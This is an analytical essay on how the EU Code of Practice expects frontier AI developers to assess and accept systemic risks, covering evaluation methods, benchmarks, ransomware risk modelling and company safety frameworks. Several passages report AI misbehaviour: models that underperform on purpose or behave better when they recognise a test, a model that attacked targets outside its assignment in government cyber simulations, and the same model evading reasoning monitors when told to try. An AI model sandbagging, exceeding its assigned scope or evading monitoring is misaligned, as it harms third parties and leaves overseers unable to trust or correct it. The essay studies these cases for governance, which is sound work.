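After listing the systemic risks, a signatory to the Code has to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The signatory writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model, connects the test results to possible harm, and keeps monitoring the model after release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The steps are sensible in principle, but some rest on much better methods than others.

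### Scenarios and outside information

Under Measure 2.2, a signatory develops "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and decides how many to write and in how much detail. "Cyber offence" is too broad to test, so a useful scenario has a specific attacker, target and method. For example, a gang of ten might break into medium-sized firms through unpatched software, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Testers would then check whether the model can exploit flaws in web software, but would not need to test its knowledge of power stations.

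The choice of scenarios limits what an assessment can find, because a danger that no scenario covers may never be tested. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) selected nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that were already common and dropped those in which they expected AI to make little difference. This saves work, but it relies on a judgement about AI's effect before that effect has been assessed. They acknowledge that their approach cannot handle an entirely new kind of attack.

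Measure 3.1 covers information from sources other than the model. Signatories can search the web and incident databases, review the literature, interview experts, survey the public, forecast trends or look at what rival models can do. In the ransomware scenario, a company would use these methods to find out how many gangs exist and how often victims pay, which it could not learn by testing the model.

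### What counts as a good test

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code's examples range from sets of questions to "human uplift studies", which compare people who have the model with people who don't, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it.

Appendix 3 sets the standard for these tests in a full assessment. Samwald and colleagues require three qualities:

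- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Testers can support it with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the model did not see the answers in training.
- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. Testers should document how their setting differs from the real one.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get the same result with the same materials, for example because the company has given the AI Office its data and code.

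The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. They must at least match what the misusers in the scenario could do. If the gang has a million dollars and several months, typing a few questions into the ordinary chatbot won't show what the gang could get from the model. The tester may need to retrain the model, connect it to hacking tools or give it more computing power. The tests must also reflect the tools and software that ordinary customers are likely to use with the model.

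An evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. It should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineers to notice when a software bug or a refusal has made the model look less capable than it is. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

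The company must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for models that closely resemble one already considered safe. The second is for a company that looks for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. That company must then treat the missing outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives no figure for how much this uncertainty should count, so it could have very little effect on the decision.

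### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Human uplift studies come closest to testing whether a model makes it significantly easier to obtain a weapon, which is the question behind the Code's CBRN risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

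Seventy-six participants were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

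The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded.

So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large difference, so it doesn't prove that the models didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a model cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to one multiplying them by about two and a half. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

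The other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

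The trial is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict how much a model helps novices in practice. Leading models were outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory they frequently gave novices the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. A company that had only the benchmark scores would probably have predicted a larger effect. However, the participants were mostly undergraduates, and the models are now more than a year old. A trained biologist would ask better questions, and newer models may answer them better.

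A trial like this is also slow. This one ran for 39 sessions, nearly twice the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days, and the results came out six months after it ended. A company that releases a model every few months could not repeat the trial each time without long delays. The company could run one occasionally and use quicker tests to check whether a new model is different, but this trial gives reason to doubt that those tests track the real effect.

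### What the public benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks are the easiest tests to run, because anyone can put the same questions to every model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six benchmarks cover the Code's list of capabilities and propensities. More than half of the 194,955 questions came from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. A language model sorted the questions into the Code's categories, and human experts labelled a sample of 597 to check the sorting.

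On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. All three abilities are central to loss of control, a risk that every signatory has to assess.

The zero is less alarming than it sounds, because all six benchmarks are question-and-answer tests, which could hardly show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks. The six also do not include SecureBio, a specialised biology test, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Their study supports the conclusion that popular benchmarks are not enough on their own, but it is not evidence that companies lack better tests.

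A more recent project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), starts from benchmarks designed for safety and sorts them under the Code's four specified risks. It tests each model on the original questions, on reworded versions with the same intent, and in longer scenarios where the model acts as an agent. If a model refuses a dangerous request only in its published wording, the reworded version should expose this. The results are letter grades, which are easy to read, but a C for cyber offence gives little idea of how likely an attack is.

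### Tests that a model recognises or outgrows

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The Code treats this as a form of deception and requires testers to minimise the risk of it, including the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, published evidence of the problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use,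 so a low score is reassuring only if testers can show that the model would have behaved the same way without recognising the test.

Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. A company whose model exceeds the limit cannot tell by how much, so it cannot tell whether its next model is slightly or vastly more capable.

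Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, are a harder test because the model must carry out a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute used simulations to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, and succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

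That is evidence about what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and exam questions probably wouldn't have revealed it. It doesn't show how likely such an attack on a real company is, because the company's defenders may be more alert than a simulation's designers assume, and the public version of the model has filters.

### A ransomware gang in figures

Measure 3.3 requires the signatory to model the risk by setting out the paths that lead from the AI model to the harm. Murray and colleagues do this with four quantities:

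expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The table applies the formula to the ransomware gang. The figures without AI come from an example by Murray and colleagues, who describe it as highly uncertain. The figures with the model are invented for illustration.

| Input | Without the model | With the model (invented) | What a test of the model can supply |
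|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | Almost nothing directly |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 220 | How fast the model does some of the work |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 9% | Evidence on the technical steps |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.85 million | Very little |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$102 million** | **$202 million** | |

No input rises by more than about 40%, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the expected damage nearly doubles. A company that assessed each change separately could easily dismiss each one as small.

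The chance of success is itself a product, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. Once the gang has enough control of a computer, Murray and colleagues give it a 65% chance of moving through the network, 90% of collecting the files, 90% of keeping remote control of its software and 80% of encrypting the data. Together these come to

0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.42

The remaining steps, including the initial break-in, bring the overall chance down to 6.4%. Help with an easy step makes little difference to this figure. If AI raised the chance of collecting the files from 90% to 100%, the overall chance would rise by only a ninth, to about 7.1%, whereas doubling the chance of a difficult break-in would double the overall chance. A company can use such a model to identify which abilities it most needs to test.

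### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them, and Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles. The benchmarks fit steps such as breaking in fairly well but, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, fit ransom negotiations badly.

Even where the fit is good, a benchmark score doesn't give the probability of harm, so somebody has to judge how much more often a criminal gang would break into a real company's systems using a model that can solve a given benchmark task. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found no cyber benchmark that linked its scores to a concrete threat, such as autonomous ransomware. It proposed relying on expert judgment at first, as the US nuclear regulator does when estimating the risks of power plants.

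The figures without AI also involve plenty of judgement. To get ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these are teams of about ten people, that 40% of the teams attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine, which they rounded up. They considered anywhere from one to 40 gangs plausible. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected damage without AI could be from $10 million to $410 million a year.

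That uncertainty is far larger than the effect of the AI model in the example, but it does not change the ratio of damage with the model to damage without it. If the model nearly doubles the damage from ten gangs, it also nearly doubles the damage from one or 40, as long as it helps them all equally. The method is therefore better at estimating the relative increase in damage than the total damage, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable requires both.

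To estimate the effect of AI in this scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave about 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

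For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers. On the one scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as theirs.

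Some results may also be side effects of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Part of the reason lies in how the researchers turned a range of estimates for a quantity into an average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the range for the number of gangs without AI is 1 to 40, with 10 most likely and an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert also thinks 10 is most likely with AI, but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average is 10. The average falls by about a quarter even though the expert predicted no change in the most likely number. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges like this one.

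They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their calculations leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, both of which could make the estimates too high. They may also have underestimated rare disasters, which would make the estimates too low. The AI systems they rated as the best available date from 2025. Even so, a critic who thinks there are 50 gangs can change that number and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a general written assurance.

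### Why "moderate" is a permitted answer

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but lets them choose the format. They may use figures, a position on a grid (such as "unlikely" and "high impact"), or a single label, for which the Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples.

There are good reasons to allow this. Ransomware attacks leave victims, payments and insurance claims to count, but a provider estimating the chance of losing control of a model has no comparable record. If the Code required a percentage, the provider might invent one, and readers might trust it more than they should. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), aims to cover all four specified risks, but its method has mostly been applied to cyberattack risks so far. The paper does not claim that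 the method works for more diffuse risks, such as disruption of the labour market.

A risk estimate given in words instead of numbers is very hard to prove wrong. If a company predicts that a model will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold, anyone can later compare the prediction with the actual losses. If it predicts a "significant" increase, almost any outcome will fit, so both the company and the AI Office learn less from the company's mistakes.

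Verbal ratings also hide changes in risk. In the ransomware example, a company could rate the risk "moderate" at both $102 million and $202 million, and so report no change after the expected damage had nearly doubled. Two companies can use the same word for very different risks. A signatory eventually has to judge whether the overall risk from its model is acceptable, but it cannot add up several "moderate" ratings to do so. A single rating may also fail to show whether the company expects frequent minor harm or a small chance of catastrophe.

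The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Because the limit is a number, engineers can design to it and inspectors can check the calculation. But the aviation industry had decades of flights and accidents to learn from, and aircraft components behave much more predictably than a language model.

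Broad ranges are a decent compromise, and the Code allows them. A company might estimate a 1–5% yearly chance of an attack that causes €100 million to €1 billion of damage, which gives an expected loss of €1 million to €50 million a year. That range is wide, but the company has committed itself to an estimate that later events could contradict.

A signatory must also estimate risks with methods that are at least state of the art. If numerical estimates become common for cyberattacks, a company that only describes the risk as "moderate" will find it harder to claim it has met this standard. For now, it can point out that the people who developed one of the most detailed numerical methods advise against relying on the figures.

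### Who decides what the state of the art is?

The phrase "at least state-of-the-art" applies to model evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimation. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time.

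If best practice were enough, companies could keep the standard low by all running the same modest tests. The state of the art goes further, so a signatory cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use it too. The duty also stays current without any change to the text.

Like the Act, though, the Code does not say who decides where the forefront is. Article 55's requirement for "standardised protocols" makes this harder, because a protocol usually becomes standard after many people have used it for some time, and by then researchers may be using newer ones. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving companies too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working system.

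In practice, the company first chooses its methods and explains that choice to the AI Office, which can challenge it. Signatories accept that they should read the chapter together with any guidance the AI Office issues. Researchers influence the choice by publishing better methods or exposing the faults of existing ones. In a dispute, the Court would make the final decision. Until it rules, the AI Office probably has the most influence, because a company that wants to avoid an investigation will pay attention to the methods the Office asks about.

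The newest method may not be a good one. Simulated experts are arguably among the most advanced methods of risk estimation, but the researchers who tried them call them experimental. Appendix 3 reduces this problem for model evaluations by requiring them to be valid and reproducible as well as advanced, but it sets no such requirements for risk modelling or risk estimation. A company could therefore use results from excellent tests in a new but unreliable calculation and still have an argument that it followed the Code.

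A company can't adopt a better test that a competitor has developed and kept secret. The Code encourages signatories to share their methods but does not require it. The fair reading is that a company must use the best methods it can reasonably find out about.

This probably doesn't mean that every release needs a laboratory trial, since the Code also requires the depth of an assessment to be proportionate to the risk. But a company that relies only on written biology tests should explain why they are good enough, now that a trial has shown how poorly such tests can predict what novices achieve.

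### When a new model resembles an old one

A signatory does not have to repeat the full process for every model. Under Appendix 2, it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full process, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

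The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different scenario, the model does no better than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard very small gains on the benchmarks. If the model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluations for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

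This makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the company has already examined thoroughly. The rule for older models is less strict, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full process. But that rule is of little use for the most advanced models, which score well above those of early 2025 on most benchmarks.

The benchmark comparison is the weak point. If both models get almost every question right, equal scores cannot show that they are equally capable. The Code calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors, but a margin doesn't help much when the test can no longer distinguish the models. In that case, a company should use a harder test, even if it takes longer.

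### Watching the model after release

Under Measure 3.5, the assessment continues as long as the model is on the market. Signatories can collect complaints from users, pay people who find faults, look for signs of misuse in forums and known malware, or analyse records of use in ways that protect privacy. A signatory that builds its own products on the model also has to monitor the model in those products.

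The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the written reasoning of both. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies here. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable because outside researchers have no product to sell and may think of a scenario the company missed.

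Monitoring could also improve the estimates. A company that predicted its model would double the damage from ransomware could compare that prediction with later losses and correct its inputs. The comparison would be rough because victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputation, criminals publish little about their failures, and ransom payments can change sharply from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

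Observing how a model is used is harder still when anyone can download it. The company cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it depends on public forums, incident reports and outside researchers. It also cannot take those copies back.

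## Who decides when a systemic risk is acceptable?

The company that makes the model decides first. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a limit on how much systemic risk a model may carry. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each signatory writes its own rules for what is acceptable, explains them to the AI Office and promises not to proceed with a model that fails them. The Commission can disagree with the result, but it has not published a figure of its own.

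### What a signatory promises

The company sets out the rules in its Framework, its standing document on how it manages systemic risk. For each specified risk, it has to define risk tiers, levels set in advance that trigger particular safeguards. A CBRN tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though a company may also include the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. For a risk the company finds in its open search, such as discrimination, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

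A company can still release a model that reaches a tier. It must outline in its Framework the safeguards that each tier requires, and it then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, which gives it time to prepare.

The judgement has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for the possibility that the model may improve after the tests, that the testers may have missed part of its ability, and that users may find ways round the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

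The company must then decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. Suppose it accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 from each of the four specified risks. If the risks are independent, it accepts about 4 in 1,000 overall. If ten companies do the same, the yearly chance that at least one catastrophe happens is

1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 3.9%

The Code makes each company consider the first total. Nobody has to consider the second, because each signatory answers only for its own models.

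Under Measure 4.2, a signatory promises to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The measure has no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up. If the risks aren't acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

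A company must also justify how its tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable. "Acceptable" therefore has to mean more than "below the threshold the company set", because otherwise any threshold would be justified. But Commitment 4 does not define the word, so a company could set its threshold too high and no one could prove by how much.

### A cyber tier, worked through

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that companies can adapt to write a Framework for the Code. Its tier for cyber offence begins when a fully elicited model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

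Suppose that a company adopts this tier and its tests give a result of 5 hours, with a statistical range of 3.5 to 7. (All the figures in this example except the eight hours are invented.) The model seems to be below the line. But with the company's earlier models, outsiders using better tools later managed tasks half as long again as the company's testers had. A cautious company would start from the top of the range, which is 1.4 times the result, and then allow for the missed ability:

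5 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 10.5 hours

The company therefore treats the model as having reached the tier. With this margin, any test result above about 3.8 hours would put the model in the tier. If the company had allowed only for the missed ability, it would have calculated 7.5 hours and cleared the model. The Code's word "appropriate" allows both calculations, so the choice of margin can affect the decision more than the test result does.

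Reaching the tier triggers safeguards. METR suggests checking the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber functions, monitoring for misuse, and using refusals and filters. Suppose for simplicity that the only danger is the ransomware gang from the previous section, and that without safeguards the model would add $100 million a year to expected damage. The company has decided to accept up to $20 million.

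Its testers think the safeguards would prevent 90% of the added damage, leaving $10 million, which passes. But the margin must also cover the chance that attackers get round the safeguards, so the company lowers its estimate to 70%, which leaves $30 million and fails. Under Measure 4.2 it cannot release the model in this form. It removes the ability to write exploits from the general version, offers that ability only to security firms it has vetted, and assesses the risk again. The cautious estimate is now 85%, which leaves $15 million, and the company goes ahead.

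Critics could dispute every number in this calculation, but unlike the others, the $20 million limit could not come from a test. It is a decision about how much damage other people should bear. With a limit of $10 million, the company would have had to withhold the model. METR also quotes an example of a limit on overall risk, a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Many people would probably find that far too high, but stating the limit as a number at least lets them object to it.

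The tier will also become outdated. Once models outgrow the tests, as they already have with METR's measurements of task length, a company needs a higher tier that is measurable and not yet reached, but it can no longer measure how capable the model is.

### The written reasons

The company explains its decision in the Model Report, which is due before release. Measure 7.2 calls for a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the same report, it compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce it.

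The conditions may be the most useful part. In the example, the company might write that its reasoning fails if criminals regularly pass its identity checks, or if outside testers get results above 10.5 hours. Either event would then require the company to reconsider, and it could hardly say it had not foreseen the problem. The AI Office can check specific conditions like these, but not a promise to reconsider "if circumstances change".

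The report must also describe how the company reached the decision and whether governments, evaluators or other outsiders influenced it, though the Code does not require the company to give any of them a vote.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's public policies can be compared fairly closely with the Code. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

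In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, and called the older policy the foundation of its approach. The older policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document's definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI does not say how likely such an event may be before it holds a model back, so neither definition sets a limit on risk.

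Astra was the first model to reach Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's policy is to treat a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, which is the kind of safety margin the Code asks for.

In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, used two previously unknown flaws, and broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026) but judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions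 at first.

The release did not in itself break the rule on proceeding. The Code lets a company release a model that has reached a tier if the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI says in its newer framework that it will not deploy a model otherwise. The difficulty is how to interpret "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, objected that it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. It also said the Critical threshold for cyber sounded extremely high, but OpenAI's own model reached that threshold in less than a year and a half.

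OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with its earlier promises. The *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. During the summer it paused training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether it kept the promise depends on whether those controls already met a Critical standard, which the 2025 policy had left to be defined later.

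OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as planned, and OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September do not mention a new version.

The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same words as Critical, so Astra has presumably reached it, and OpenAI now also needs a higher tier under the Code. The full Framework that the company gives the AI Office may already contain one, but it is hard to write a measurable tier for a model that gets full marks on a leading test.

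The other problem is harmful manipulation. Because it is a specified risk, the Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers for it and doesn't let them choose other criteria. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, estimates probability and severity only for the other three specified risks, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may well be right about monitoring, and METR left the manipulation tier in its template blank. But a company that thinks the Code is wrong on this point should persuade the AI Office to change it.

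Astra is also a good example of a condition that belongs in a Model Report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning when testers told it to try. The company did not think this outweighed its other evidence that the model was better behaved than its predecessor. If Astra began to evade monitoring without being told to, a large part of the case for releasing it would fail.

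### Other companies' lines

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared companies' late-2025 policies with Measure 4.1. Some of the policies have since changed, but the comparison shows how differently companies approach the same task.

| Company and policy | Where the line lies | What should happen there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical capabilities, mostly described in words | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
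| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capabilities for CBRN weapons and for automating AI research, mostly described in words | Stronger security and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" described in words, with an exploratory one for manipulation | A mitigation plan, or no deployment until the company has dealt with the risk |
| Meta, July 2025 | How far the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe | No release at "high", no further development at "critical" |
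| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical scores on two tests | No safeguard tied to the scores |

The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds to specific tests, which is a weakness because the Code requires measurable tiers. Google DeepMind's levels come closer to the Code's rule on proceeding, because the company may suspend deployment until it has addressed the risk. But these levels also describe in words how much a model helps an attacker.

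Meta has not signed the Code. Its rules for when to stop look the firmest, but the word "uniquely" weakens them. If a rival's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and the rules might never apply.

xAI was the only one to use numbers throughout. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The first figure sounds strict, but an attacker can ask again. If a model answers 5% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is

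1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The attempts would not be fully independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. The figures also measure how the model behaves, whereas the Code requires tiers to be based on what it can do. A model that could design a weapon but refused 96% of requests would pass xAI's test. xAI's thresholds, though the most exact, may therefore have fit Measure 4.1 worst.

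### Moving the line

Critics of this system object that companies assess their own work. They also point out that a company can change the standard once it becomes inconvenient, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened earlier promises.

Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium". The policy is narrower than the report suggests, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These are real limits, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met them.

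Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were not adequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic does itself, and includes regular Risk Reports with outside review.

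In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI takes a fairly favourable view of the change. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, and says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic and its rivals act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points can be true. An honest policy is more useful than an empty promise, but employees and investors who trusted the old policy could not have known that the company wouldn't follow it.

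Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has continued to change, and version 3.4, dated 8 July, was the fourth revision in under five months. A revision does not necessarily weaken the policy. Anthropic described the textual changes in version 3.1, for example, as minor clarifications.

Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be quite dangerous without crossing a threshold. Under the Code, Anthropic must still judge whether that danger is acceptable, because the CBRN risk includes help for experts.

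The competitor exception does not carry over into the Code. If Anthropic concluded that a model's systemic risks were unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would prevent it from proceeding however close its rivals were. The company has dropped that constraint from its own policy. Under the Code, a company that does not want to pause has an incentive to judge the risk acceptable, perhaps by arguing that rivals already offer similar capabilities and its own model adds little. That argument will sometimes be correct, but if every company makes it, the total risk keeps growing through small increases that each look harmless.

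### Why not simply set a number?

Aviation seems to offer an alternative. In the US, a public regulator sets the limit for the worst failures at less than one in a billion flight hours, and a manufacturer cannot relax it just because a competitor has a new aircraft. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the report of a 2025 meeting at Oxford, describes numerical estimates of likelihood and severity as leading practice in both aviation and nuclear safety.

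Copying this for AI is difficult, partly because there is so little experience. Suppose that ten frontier models each run for a year without causing a catastrophe. If each model has a yearly chance p of causing one, the chance that all ten get through the year is (1 − p)^10, which is still about 5% when p is 26%. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, a perfect record would show only that the yearly chance per model is below about one in four, which would not be enough to license an aircraft.

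Aircraft engineers calculate the risk of a crash from the failure rates of parts they have tested separately, so they don't have to wait for billions of flight hours. Language models have no comparable parts. A bolt also fails at much the same rate whoever is flying the plane, whereas many of the dangers from language models come from people who look for whatever the safeguards miss. A filter that stops 99% of ordinary misuse may stop almost none once somebody publishes a way around it.

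A regulator would also have to choose between a limit for each model and a limit for the whole industry. A limit per model would allow more total risk with each new release, while an industry-wide limit would have to be divided among competitors. A limit chosen without good evidence could itself do harm if companies built their models to satisfy a poor measure.

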